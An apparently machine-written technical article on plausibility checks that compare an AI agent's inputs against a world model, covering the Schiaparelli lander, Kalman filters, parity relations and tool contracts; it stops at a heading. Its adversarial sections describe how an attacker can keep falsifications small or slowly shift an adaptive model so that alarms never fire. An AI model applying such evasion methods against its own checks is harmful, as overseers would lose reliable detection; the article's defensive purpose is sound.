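# Model-based plausibility checks for catching corrupted or adversarial inputs to AI agents

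## What a plausibility check is

A plausibility check is a test that a computer system applies to incoming information before acting on it. The system uses what it already knows to predict roughly what a sensor or data source should report next, then raises an alarm if the actual report differs too much from the prediction. The technique comes from fault detection and isolation, a field of control engineering, and engineers have applied it to machines ranging from aircraft to particle accelerators. An AI agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes, decides and acts, such as a policy that steers a robot or a language model that looks things up and places orders through software tools. Agents face the same problem of unreliable inputs, because they can act only on what their sensors and tools report.

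The loss of a European Mars lander is a well-documented case of a missing plausibility check. On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli module was about 3.7 km above Mars when its computer calculated that the module was already below the ground and switched off the braking thrusters. The public version of the agency's inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), traces the error to the opening of the parachute at about twice the speed of sound. The capsule then swung faster than its inertial measurement unit, which senses rotation and acceleration, could register. The unit flagged that it had reached the top of its range, and while the flag was up, the software calculated the capsule's orientation as if it were rotating steadily at that maximum rate. The capsule was actually swinging back and forth, so the calculated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees,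 or nearly upside down.

The error did no harm for about a minute. Then the radar altimeter came on and returned accurate distances to the ground. The radar measures along the capsule's axis, so the software multiplies each distance by the cosine of the capsule's tilt to get a height. At a tilt of 165 degrees the cosine is about −0.97, so a measured distance of 4 km becomes a height of about −3.9 km. The software did not check whether a negative height was possible. The computer released the parachute, fired the thrusters for three seconds and shut them off, and the lander hit the surface about 34 seconds later at roughly 150 metres per second.

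Schiaparelli had a plausibility check of sorts. Its software compared the changes in height and velocity derived from the radar with those derived from the inertial unit, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had considered only a faulty radar as the explanation for such a mismatch, and had not provided for the case in which the radar was right and the orientation estimate was wrong. Because the module could not land without its radar, they had programmed the computer to use the radar regardless.

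The inquiry board recommended several tests that need very little knowledge of Mars. Height cannot be negative or fall from 3.7 km to below zero in one second, and vertical acceleration during the final descent cannot exceed gravity. A radar echo was itself evidence that the capsule was not upside down, because an upside-down capsule's radar would have pointed at the sky. The board believed that a landing might still have been possible with the equipment on board, although the computer would also have needed a backup mode to switch to after the alarm. The lack of a check was not the only problem. According to Tolker-Nielsen, the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, as the project team believed it did.

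### Where the check sits

An agent works in a repeating loop. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the safety of agents that predict the consequences of their actions, divides this loop into six stages. The agent takes in observations, updates its picture of the current state, predicts possible futures, evaluates them and plans, acts, and learns from the feedback. An input is anything that enters the loop from outside, such as a sensor reading, a camera image or the output of a software tool.

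A plausibility check fits most naturally between the first stage and the second, before the input changes the agent's picture of the world. Checking later is usually worse because errors pass from one stage to the next. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot whose internal state loses track of a partly hidden obstacle. The robot predicts a clear path, its planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. Each stage after the first works correctly on what it received. A false value in the agent's memory can also make the next prediction wrong, which makes the next check unreliable.

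A corrupted input is one that misreports the world, whatever the cause. Silent errors, which are wrong values that arrive in the right format and without an error message, are hard to catch. Ordinary software tests for missing fields or malformed numbers miss them. To catch one, the agent needs some idea of what the value should have been.

That idea comes from a world model, which is an explicit description of how the state of the world changes and what the agent should observe as a result. A world model can be an equation that an engineer wrote or a neural network trained on past data. Wang and colleagues use the term only for learned models. The residual is the difference between the model's prediction and the input the agent receives.

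In the ideal case the residual is zero when all is well and nonzero when something is wrong. As Eichler, Branlard and Timm (2022), in *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method*, point out, no real system behaves like this, because noise and effects that the model leaves out keep the residual away from exactly zero. The check therefore needs a threshold, the size of residual above which it raises an alarm. (Many checks first compute a statistic from several residuals and set the threshold on that.)

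A check that uses a threshold can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is an alarm on a correct input, and a missed detection is a corrupted input that passes without an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct inputs that trigger an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of corrupted inputs that trigger one. Lowering the threshold catches more corrupted inputs but also causes more false alarms.

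False alarms can shut down a machine unnecessarily, as happened at the European XFEL, a large X-ray laser in Germany. The machine accelerates electrons in several hundred superconducting cavities. Sometimes part of a cavity wall stops superconducting and the accelerating field collapses, which is called a quench. The laboratory's detector monitored one number, a measure of how well the cavity holds its energy, and cut the power when that number fell below its running average by a set margin, typically 10% of the normal value. But a motor adjusting the equipment can produce the same drop, and so can corrupted digital data, and the detector cut the power in those cases too. Eichler and colleagues instead used the known physics of the cavity, which relates several measured signals to each other, to compute a residual from all of them. Different kinds of anomaly affected the residual differently,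 so operators could use it to distinguish real quenches from false ones.

Working out which input or component caused the alarm is called fault isolation. It is a separate job from detection, and Schiaparelli shows how much can depend on it. The software detected the disagreement correctly, but the designers had decided in advance what the cause of such a disagreement would be, and they were wrong.

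### From spare sensors to models

The older way to guard against a bad sensor is to install several of the same kind. With three, if two agree, the third reading can be rejected. This is the simplest form of redundancy, which means having more information than is needed to determine a system's state, so that the sources can be compared. It works, but the extra sensors add expense and weight, and in the 1970s engineers began to look for ways to use fewer.

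*Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (Beard, 1971), an early and influential doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes spare components, which sit idle until something breaks, from components whose functions overlap. For example, three gyroscopes at right angles to one another can together measure rotation in every direction. A fourth gyroscope mounted parallel to one of them can replace only that one, but if it is tilted to pick up some rotation in all three directions, it can replace any of them. The tilted arrangement requires more computation because no sensor duplicates another, so readings have to be compared using the angles between the sensors.

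Beard extended the idea to sensors that measure different quantities. He proposed a "detection filter", which continuously uses the commands sent to the machine and the readings that come back to calculate what the sensors would show if nothing had failed. Engineers now call the gap between the expected and actual readings the residual. They already used filters that predict sensor readings to estimate a system's state, but those filters were designed to make errors die away as fast as possible. Beard designed his to make certain errors stand out. In the simplest case, when the sensors together reveal the full state, a failed control device pushes the residual in one fixed direction, which identifies the device. In *Multimode Diagnosis for Switched Affine Systems with Noisy Measurement*, Dong, Sharifi Kolarijani and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) credit Beard's thesis as the origin of this family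 of methods, which were meant to replace duplicate hardware.

Other methods followed quickly. Alan Willsky, also at MIT, reviewed them in *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975), which covers filters tuned to particular failures and statistical tests on a filter's prediction errors. He then helped to build a check for NASA's F-8, an aircraft that the pilot flew through a digital computer instead of mechanical linkages. In *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification for the NASA F-8 DFBW*, Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1978) observed that the third sensor in a set of three mainly serves to show which of the other two is wrong when they disagree. They kept two sensors of each type and used a model for this purpose instead of a third sensor.

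The computer first compared the twin sensors. If one read persistently higher than the other, either that one was too high or the other was too low, and the comparison could not show which. The computer then checked each twin against the other instruments on board. For example, one set of gyroscopes measures how fast the aircraft is turning and another measures its angle, and the turning rate added up over time has to match the change in angle. Whichever twin broke such a relation was the faulty one. The computer also ran these model tests on a timer, because effects such as heat can shift both twins by the same amount and leave no difference between them.

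Deckert and colleagues reported success on simulated failures and on failures that they added to recorded flight data. For each type of instrument, they set a size of error that mattered. They counted a missed alarm when their method failed to detect an error larger than that, and a false alarm when it raised an alarm but the error was less than half that size. Between those two sizes, they accepted either outcome. This convention is sensible because error rates mean little unless we know how large an error has to be before it counts.

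In this design the model replaced the third sensor and left the second in place. The wider aim was to save more hardware. AGARD's *Fault Tolerance Design and Redundancy Management Techniques* (1980), a NATO lecture series, gives the reasons: avionics are expensive, and the weight of extra equipment reduces an aircraft's performance. However, Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983) point out in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* that every method of failure detection relies on redundancy, by which they mean relations among the measured variables. A model therefore cannot check a quantity that has no known relation to anything else the agent observes.

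### A stock-keeping example

The same reasoning applies far from aircraft. Consider a purchasing agent, a language model connected to a company's warehouse software, which decides every day how much of each product to order. For each product it reads three figures: the stock on hand, the goods received since the previous day and the goods shipped. These figures have to fit together:

today's stock = yesterday's stock + goods received − goods shipped

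This one line is the agent's world model. It is not exact, because items break, go missing or turn up on the wrong shelf without anyone recording it. If these unrecorded changes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 units a day, and the records are otherwise accurate, the residual will usually be within a few units of zero.

Suppose yesterday's stock was 830 units, 120 came in and 150 went out, so the model predicts 800. The warehouse tool reports 900. The residual is 900 − 800 = 100 units, or 100 / 4 = 25 standard deviations. Ordinary breakage and misplacement do not plausibly explain a gap that large.

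The report looks normal on its own, since it is a whole number in the right field with no error message. If the agent's rule is to bring stock up to 1,000 units, accepting the report means ordering 100 units when the company needs 200. A plausibility check can hold the order before the agent places it.

From the alarm alone, the agent can tell that the figures don't fit the model, but not which figure is wrong. A miscount of today's stock would explain the residual, but so would an error of 100 in yesterday's stock, the goods received or the goods shipped. For example, a delivery of 100 units may have arrived and nobody entered it, in which case today's surprising count is correct.

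### Faults, adversaries and hunches

The errors discussed so far have been accidents, such as a clerk typing a 9 for an 8 or a database returning an old record. The size of an accidental error doesn't depend on the check's threshold, and many are large enough that the check has a good chance of catching them. An adversarial input is a corrupted input that someone chose in order to mislead the agent. That person can decide how large the error is, when it begins and which figures it affects. For example, a thief in the warehouse who knows about the check can keep each day's falsification small, or alter two figures together so that they still agree.

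The difference between accidental and deliberate faults affects how much a test result can show. Deckert and colleagues concentrated on sensors that read too high or too low by a constant amount. They had no descriptions of how the instruments failed, thought constant errors were likely, and expected a method that looked for these to find most other failures too. That is a reasonable assumption for a gyroscope but a poor one for an attacker who looks for errors the designers left out. A detection rate measured on accidental faults is therefore weak evidence of how well a check detects deliberate ones.

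A language model needs a separate check even though its training text gives it some sense of what is likely in a warehouse. It may flag 900 as high, but it may also accept the figure, because 900 units is an ordinary amount of stock. The number looks odd only when the expected figure is calculated from 830, 120 and 150. An implicit sense of what is likely involves no prediction made before the report arrives, so there is no residual to measure and no threshold to set. The model's judgement can also shift with the wording of the request. When the input contains text as well as numbers, that text can sway the judgement, whereas a subtraction gives the same result whatever the accompanying message says.

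People can also inspect the explicit model. A manager can read the stock equation and object to it, or run it over a year of past records and count the false alarms it would have raised. But an explicit check protects the agent only where someone has found a relation that the inputs should obey. The stock equation cannot test whether a price is right or a supplier is genuine, though a language model's vaguer judgement might at least raise a doubt about either.

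## Choosing the model to check against

The stock equation works because we can write down how its figures are related. For other inputs, the designer needs another source of predictions. The options are physical laws and geometry, bookkeeping rules, a neural network trained on past data, and a language model that predicts its next input. Physical laws and bookkeeping rules give the most exact predictions, but only for certain quantities. Neural networks and language models can predict almost any input, but their predictions are much harder to verify.

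### Physical laws and geometry

Physics relates quantities such as speed and position, or heat and temperature. Geometry relates positions to one another. For example, the joint angles of a robot arm determine where its hand is. Often the prediction is only a limit, as in the tests that the Schiaparelli inquiry board recommended.

Suppose the warehouse has a cold room holding 5,000 kg of food. A probe inside the crates reports their temperature to the purchasing agent, which reorders food that has spoiled. If the cooling fails, about 2 kilowatts of heat leak in through the walls. Warming a kilogram of food by one degree takes about 3.5 kilojoules, so the food warms by

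(2 × 3,600) / (5,000 × 3.5) ≈ 0.4 °C per hour

A report that the food warmed by 5 °C in ten minutes is almost certainly false, and a check can catch it before the agent replaces the whole stock.

The numbers in the law can go out of date even though the law still holds. For example, if the company ships half the food, the rest warms twice as fast. An open door lets in far more heat than the walls do, and the limit has to allow for that or the check will raise false alarms. Most of the work is engineering time spent finding the relation, measuring its constants, and remeasuring them when the equipment changes. The calculation takes almost no computing power.

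### Ledgers and tool contracts

Business software rarely involves physical laws, but it has rules that can be used to check inputs in the same way. A ledger such as the stock equation predicts a new total from the old total and the recorded changes. An invariant is a condition that should always hold, such as that no order arrives before it leaves. These rules can give exact predictions. When a ledger's prediction is wrong, the cause is usually an unrecorded event, so its accuracy depends on the company's record-keeping. Ledgers also become outdated when procedures change. If the company starts to accept returns and nobody adds them to the stock equation, a day with 60 returned items produces a residual of 60 even when the count is correct.

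A tool contract attaches such rules to a particular tool, stating what must be true before the agent calls it and what must be true of the result. The idea comes from a method for proving programs correct that Tony Hoare published in 1969. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model agents.

ToolGate keeps a list of facts that it treats as established, which Liu and colleagues call the symbolic state. Each entry has a key, a value and a type, such as "location", "New York" and "text". Every tool has a precondition, which is a true-or-false test on this list. The agent can call the tool only if the test passes. A weather tool, for instance, requires the list to contain a location. When the tool returns a result, the program applies the postcondition, a second true-or-false test that can use both the list and the result. With S for the list at step k, r for the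 result and Q for the postcondition, the update rule is:

- if Q(S<sub>k</sub>, r) is true and r is well formed, then S<sub>k+1</sub> = Update(S<sub>k</sub>, r)
- otherwise S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub>

In the second case the program discards the result and tries another tool. The rule matters because later tests and the model's own reasoning rely on the list, so one bad entry could affect many steps.

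How much protection this gives depends on what the postcondition tests. In one worked example, a first weather tool returns 72 degrees and sunny for New York, and the program discards the result because the contract also requires a humidity figure. A second tool returns the same weather with a humidity of 65 and passes, which confirms the report the program discarded. The program would have accepted a temperature of 720 degrees, because the contract requires only that the temperature be a number.

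Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on ToolBench, a benchmark built on more than 16,000 web services, and on MCP-Universe, in which agents work with live software such as maps and code repositories. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent, ToolGate completed between 85.5% and 93.0% of tasks in the three ToolBench groups, compared with 82.8% to 90.5% for the best earlier method. On MCP-Universe the average rose from 51.5% to 57.0%. Some of these differences amount to very few tasks. In repository management, ToolGate completed 15 of 33 tasks (45.5%), compared with 13 (39.4%). Removing the postconditions lowered the MCP-Universe average to 46.2%, and removing the preconditions lowered it to 52.5%.

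These figures measure how many tasks the agent finished. They don't show how many corrupted outputs ToolGate catches, because the experiments did not plant false values and count how many got through. On MCP-Universe, postconditions rejected the results of 11.8% of all tool calls, more than half of them because the result was empty. This percentage is neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, because it does not separate corrupted results from correct ones.

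A contract for the stock tool could test much more than the weather contract does:

- State: a product code (text), yesterday's stock of 830, goods received of 120 and goods shipped of 150 (whole numbers).
- Precondition: all four entries exist and none of the figures is negative.
- Postcondition: the result has the same product code and today's date. Its stock figure is a whole number, is not negative, and differs from 830 + 120 − 150 = 800 by at most 12.
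- Update: if the postcondition holds, record the figure as today's stock.

The allowance of 12 is three times the standard deviation of the unrecorded changes. The check rejects the false report of 900 only because of that last clause. It would still accept a report of 810 even if the shelves held only 795, and the agent would then order 190 units when the company needs 205.

Writing the contract into the agent's prompt would not be enough. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes constraints by how strongly a program enforces them. If a constraint is prompt-only, the program states it to the model but never verifies it. If it is code-checked, the program tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one. If it is capability-bound, the model cannot break it, for example because the program never gives the model the necessary tool. A plausibility check should be at least code-checked.

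The check also shouldn't be an optional tool. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models optional access to a simulator that exactly copied the task environment, for tasks such as navigating a room or pushing boxes. GPT-5 used it in about 21% of tasks, and six of the nine models did worse on average with access than without. The simulator was for planning rather than checking inputs, but an agent that often ignores a perfect simulator may well ignore a check too.

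Contracts also take work to write, and a company may have hundreds of tools. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) used language models to infer contracts for 100 synthetic tools. Given both documentation and logs of past calls, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced 77% of the reference contracts exactly. Agents that used its contracts to select the next tool finished 98% of their tasks, compared with 99% for the reference contracts. The logs mattered because the documentation left out details. For example, models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one event.

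These inferred contracts list which facts a tool needs and produces, but not which values are believable. Someone would still have to add a clause like the one with the 12-unit allowance. Babu and Iyer also point out that tools change and that logs can miss rare but important behaviour, and they recommend human review of contracts for high-risk tools.

### Learned dynamics models

Where nobody can write the equations, a neural network can learn from recordings of states, actions and results to predict what will happen next. This allows checks on inputs such as a camera image of a cluttered table. The method requires recordings, training and enough computing power to run the network at every step. The predictions are most reliable in situations like those in the recordings, and they get worse as the machine wears or if someone moves a camera.

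*MEND* (2026) calls a prediction a hallucination if it would almost never come true under the real dynamics. These errors accumulate when the network bases each prediction on the previous one. A check can limit this by predicting only one step ahead each time, from the latest observation. But if a corrupted observation passes the check, the next prediction starts from it.

A large residual from a learned model is also ambiguous, since it can come from a new situation or a corrupted input. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a robot that keeps learning after deployment and treats a large prediction error as a sign that it has met a situation absent from its training. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), the agent instead rejects observations that look heavily corrupted and relies on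 the model's prediction. Each approach is reasonable in its own setting, but a robot that can meet both new situations and bad sensors needs further information to tell them apart.

### Language models as predictors

A language model can predict a tool's output without an equation or recordings of the particular system. The designer gives it the history of tool calls and the next call, and asks what the tool will return. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested this on 2,170 examples from real agent runs. Another language model compared each predicted output with the real one and scored it on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The best average was 58.7 out of 100, from a model the team had trained for this task. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 without such training. Web search was the hardest area, with a best score of 37.8, and factual accuracy was the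 weakest of the five qualities.

These are average marks, so 58.7 does not mean that 58.7% of the predictions were correct. The marking is also lenient on some details that a plausibility check has to judge strictly. A prediction about something that existed before the run began, such as the contents of a file the agent did not create, only has to be plausible, because the predictor has no way to know the real answer. The number of boxes on a warehouse shelf is one such detail.

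Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, report a measure that is easier to interpret, the share of predictions that another model judged to correctly describe what an action changed. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, got 46% right in a text simulation of household tasks and 37% in one of science experiments. After training on real outcomes from each simulation, it got 57% and 72%.

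Training on a large number of real outcomes can help far more. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 497,000 logged runs of machine-learning programs to predict what a program would print without running it. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger models that were only prompted. The small model also used far less computing time per prediction. However, the new programs addressed the same 17 tasks as the training data, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

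Better models will probably raise these numbers, but they cannot supply facts missing from the prompt. Even a correct prediction is sometimes uninformative. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change a system without producing any informative output. Correctly predicting an empty reply therefore does not confirm that the file is gone.

In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) give the predictor read-only access to the live system so that it can look up the missing facts. It might read a customer's record, which points to an account, which points to a policy containing an exception. With ten possibilities at each of three steps, a predictor that follows the chain needs at most four lookups. Li and colleagues prove that a predictor that must choose all its lookups in advance can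 need close to 1,000. Agents that used these predictions to choose among plans finished 40 percentage points more tasks on average than agents whose predictor had only a fixed prompt, though this again measures task success, not the accuracy of the predictions.

A language model can write the world model once, as code or a table, instead of predicting every output. Ordinary software then runs it, which keeps the advantages of an explicit model such as the stock equation. However, the written model may be wrong in a way that is hard to see. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to formalise nine simple games, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference version exactly. The most common fault was added structure. For example, Claude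 Opus 5 invented extra bids in a bidding game that permitted only two, although the instructions ruled that out. In a plausibility check, an extra possibility like this would let an impossible report pass.

The repeated runs often gave different results, even though the requests were identical and Djaffal and colleagues had set the models' randomness to zero. The three results were equivalent to one another in only 15 of the 45 combinations of model and game, and all three matched the reference in only 4. Some mismatches may be harmless, since two people can also formalise the same game at different levels of detail. But a company that generates its world model this way should not assume that the first version is correct.

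One way to use the disagreement is to generate two descriptions and compare them. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this to build tests of whether agents follow a written manual. A language model writes a list of rules for a task and, separately, a world model of the procedure. A logic solver then searches for sequences of tool calls that one permits and the other forbids. *MANTRA* treats neither version as the truth, and a conflict leads to revision. This can catch mistakes in either version, but both come from the same manual, so a shared misreading will go unnoticed.

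### Matching the model to the check

A model used for checking should be accurate, and its information should come from somewhere other than the input it checks. Letting the predictor read the live system, as Li and colleagues do, is sensible for planning but can defeat a check. If a thief has altered the warehouse database and the predictor reads it too, the prediction will match the false figure in the report. The stock equation has the same weakness when all its figures come from one database. The company can reduce this weakness by taking receipts from the suppliers' delivery notes and shipments from the carrier's records, so that the thief would have to falsify those as well.

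The model must be precise enough to reveal the smallest error that would do harm. The stock equation easily exposes an error of 100 units but is little help against an error of 5. The model that Ko and colleagues trained predicted a program's reported score to within 5% in 78.1% of cases, so a check that raised an alarm at any larger gap would stop about 22% of correct reports. That accuracy is good enough for deciding which programs are worth running, which was their purpose, but too low for an alarm that interrupts an agent. Their model also gives a confidence score, and its predictions are more accurate when its confidence is high. A check could use only the confident predictions, but this would leave the other reports unchecked.

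The model must also allow for rare but legitimate events. Training data from ordinary weeks may not include a product recall or the correction that follows an annual stock count. Ko and colleagues kept failed runs in their training data because a model trained only on successful ones is least accurate on faulty programs. Written rules can also omit rare events, as the returned goods example shows. Besides counting false alarms, a trial on past records can show which events the designer forgot, if the records go back several years.

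### How a model learns the attacker's version of the world

A world model bases its predictions on stored values from earlier inputs, so an attacker can corrupt the predictions without changing the model. Suppose the agent accepts a report of 900 units when the shelves hold 800. The next day nothing arrives or leaves, so the model predicts 900. A second false report of 900 gives a residual of zero, while a correct report of 800 gives a residual of −100 and raises an alarm.

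If the model also adjusts its own settings, the attacker can work more slowly. Suppose a few units go missing every day, and the program estimates this loss by moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards the day's apparent loss each evening. It raises an alarm if the loss differs from the estimate by more than 12 units. Each day, a thief takes 4 units more than the current estimate and keeps them off the shipping record. Leaving ordinary variation aside, the estimate rises by 0.4 units a day, starting from zero. After 100 days it has reached 40 units, the thief has taken 2,380 units and can take 44 the next day, and the residual is still −4. If the thefts stop, the stock comes out 40 units higher than predicted and the alarm goes off. With a fixed estimate of zero, the same thefts would have triggered the alarm on day 22.

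This kind of damage can be hard to notice from the agent's performance. Che and colleagues trained copies of their small model on real observations that they had deliberately paired with the wrong actions. In the household simulation, these copies predicted correctly 27% of the time, compared with 57% after training on the right pairs. Yet when the agent could choose from a list of permitted actions, it still completed 34.6% of its tasks, compared with 37.3% with the correctly trained model. This shows that task success is a poor test of whether a world model is still sound. The experiment doesn't show how well a patient attacker would do, because it scrambled all the training targets at once.

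One defence is to keep the model's parameters fixed during the check. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes Check-VLA, which does this when it checks a robot's planned actions against a separately trained world model. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead uses live observations to estimate and correct for the model's errors. This helps when the model is wrong and the sensors are right, but if the sensors are wrong, the correction makes the predictions agree with the faulty readings.

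A frozen model eventually becomes outdated, so the company has to update it. It can use verified records, such as a hand count in which staff account for the missing goods, and keep the old version for comparison. It can also limit how far a setting may move without approval. If any loss estimate above 5 units a day required a manager's review, the thief's scheme would have triggered one within two weeks.

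## Computing the gap between prediction and observation

The purchasing agent can compute its residual with one subtraction, because the stock equation predicts the same quantity that the warehouse tool reports. Other residuals are harder to compute. The sensors may not measure the quantity that the model predicts, or several readings may arrive in different units, so that a gap of 5 can be trivial in one reading and serious in another.

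### Predicting the next reading

Control engineers often write the world model as a linear state-space model, which has two equations:

- x<sub>k+1</sub> = A x<sub>k</sub> + B u<sub>k</sub> + w<sub>k</sub>
- y<sub>k</sub> = H x<sub>k</sub> + e<sub>k</sub>

The state x describes the system at step k, for example by the position and speed of a cart. The known inputs u are usually commands to motors, and y lists the sensor readings. The matrices A and B give the next state from the current state and the inputs, and H gives the readings that the state should produce. The term w covers changes that the model leaves out, and e covers measurement errors.

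An observer is a program that runs this model alongside the real system. At each step it predicts the state (x⁻), computes the residual, and corrects its estimate (x̂) by some multiple K of the residual:

- prediction: x⁻ = A x̂ + B u
- residual: r = y − H x⁻
- new estimate: x̂ = x⁻ + K r

The correction lets the observer estimate quantities that no sensor measures. If a cart's measured position is repeatedly ahead of its predicted position, the observer raises its estimate of the cart's speed.

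The best-known observer is the Kalman filter, which also calculates how large a residual to expect when nothing is wrong. It uses covariances, which are tables of how much each number varies and how much each pair varies together. If P is the covariance of the error in the predicted state and R is the covariance of the measurement errors, the residual has covariance S = H P Hᵀ + R, and the filter sets K = P Hᵀ S⁻¹.

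For the stock balance, all of these are single numbers. A, B and H equal 1, and u is goods received minus goods shipped. The unrecorded changes have a variance of 4² = 16, as before. If staff also miscount slightly, with a variance of 5, P settles at 20 after a few days. Of this, 16 comes from the unrecorded changes and 4 from the remaining uncertainty about yesterday's stock. So S = 20 + 5 = 25, the residual has a standard deviation of 5 units, and K = 20 / 25 = 0.8.

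If yesterday's estimate was 830, the prediction is again 800. A report of 805 leaves a residual of 5, or one standard deviation, and the new estimate is 804. The false report of 900 leaves a residual of 100, or 20 standard deviations. (The earlier figure of 25 assumed perfect counts.)

If the agent accepts the false report anyway, the estimate rises to 880. If no stock moves and the tool keeps reporting 900, the residual falls to 20 the next day and 4 the day after. A constant miscount is therefore visible in the residual when it starts, but the estimate then moves toward the false count because the model has no other information about the true stock level.

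In a linear model, a fault adds a term to the residual the healthy system would have had. *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) derives this for the Kalman filter and shows that the added term depends on past commands as well as on the fault. For example, a worn motor may not change the residual while it stands still. Similarly, a tool that always reports zero shipments adds nothing to the residual on a day without shipments.

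The residual should also respond as little as possible to harmless disturbances. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (Venkateswaran and Kravaris, 2025) builds observers whose output is unaffected by chosen disturbances and directly estimates the size of the fault. It demonstrates the method on a simulated chemical reactor. The method works only if the process equations meet certain conditions and the designer knows in advance what form the fault takes, such as a sudden jump or a steady drift.

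### Cancelling the unknown state

A parity relation avoids estimating the state at all. It combines the readings so that the state cancels out. If the readings are y = H x + e and there are more of them than there are unknowns in x, there is a matrix V for which V H = 0. The residual is then

r = V y = V H x + V e = V e

and contains only the measurement errors.

Beard's tilted gyroscope makes a good example. If it leans equally towards the three gyroscopes at right angles, it should read their sum divided by √3. Suppose the true rates are 3, 2 and 1 degrees per second, so the fourth gyroscope reads 6 / √3 = 3.46. The parity matrix has a single row:

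V = (0.41, 0.41, 0.41, −0.71)

With correct readings, the residual is r = 0.41 × 6 − 0.71 × 3.46 = 0. If the first gyroscope wrongly reads 9, the sum becomes 12 and r is about 2.45. The squares of the four weights add up to 1, so if each gyroscope has independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the residual has the same standard deviation. An error of this size therefore produces a residual of more than 24 standard deviations, whatever the aircraft's true rotation.

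The weights determine how much of each gyroscope's error enters the residual, which is 41% for each of the first three and 71% for the fourth. If the fourth were parallel to the first, the second and third would have weights of zero, so their errors would not affect the residual. *Attitude Estimation and Optimal Relative Orientation of Redundant Inertial Measurement Units* (Marcus, Zanetti and Getchius, 2025) proves that the equal tilt is the best arrangement by its measure, which adds up how strongly each sensor's error affects the check.

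Parity relations can also compare readings from different times. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. It stacks the readings from several steps, subtracts the known effect of the commands, and multiplies the result by a matrix V that cancels the starting state. The original stock equation is the simplest case. The first count is 830 and the second is 900. The recorded movements lowered the stock by 30, so subtracting their effect raises the second count to 930. With V = (−1, 1), the residual is 930 − 830 = 100.

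Unlike the filter, this relation uses only the two latest counts. It needs no starting estimate, and a false report no longer affects it after two days. But it has less data to average out the noise, and it misses a repeated false report from the second day on.

The same idea works for some nonlinear machines. At the European XFEL, no sensor measures how far a cavity's natural frequency has drifted from the frequency of the machine. Eichler and colleagues use two physical expressions for this drift, both based on measured signals, and subtract one from the other. They could have used a third, but it would have required calculating more rates of change, which amplifies noise, and measuring several more constants.

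If A, B and H are unknown, the check can use recordings to determine which combinations of commands and readings are normal. *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems* (Ding, Li and Liu, 2022) defines the residual as the shortest distance from the observed combination to the set of combinations the healthy system could produce. Li, Ding and colleagues estimate that set from noisy recordings of normal operation.

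### Scaling the residual by its expected spread

A residual of 100 units means little until we know that residuals are usually around 5. Scaling also makes it possible to compare a gap in degrees with a gap in boxes. For a single reading, the check divides the residual by its standard deviation. For several, it uses the Mahalanobis distance d, which also allows for the way the residuals vary together:

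d² = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

Suppose the warehouse sells two products in similar boxes, and staff often put one on the other's shelf, so when one count is too high, the other is usually too low. Each residual has a standard deviation of 5, and their correlation is −0.8. Residuals of +6 and −6 give d² = 1.6, which is ordinary, and misplaced boxes explain it. Residuals of +6 and +6 give d² = 14.4, although each is still only 1.2 standard deviations from zero, because misplaced boxes don't raise both counts at once.

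When the model is right and the errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, d² has a chi-squared distribution, whose average equals the number of independent residuals. This gives a way to test the check itself. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) explains that the average of d² divided by the number of readings should be close to 1. A higher value means that the filter underestimates its errors or is biased, and a lower one means that it overestimates them. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) points out that this test does not require knowing the true state.

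Real systems often violate these assumptions. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (2019) gives an example where a half-second delay and an imperfect model shift the average residual away from zero, so the scaled value is misleading even when the sensors work. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) recommends calibrating the alarm on real data when the noise isn't normally distributed or when each error resembles the one before it.

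The expected spread can also depend on the reading being checked. A gyroscope's errors grow as the vehicle turns faster, so a unit that falsely reports a fast turn also makes large errors seem normal. *Fault Detection and Isolation Strategy for Redundant Inertial Measurement Units* (Zanetti, Alaniz and colleagues, 2014) compares four units and calculates the spread from the one whose reading is closest to the average of all four. It assumes that only one unit fails at a time, in which case the faulty one should be the outlier. That assumption may not hold if an attacker can alter several units.

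### Residuals from learned models

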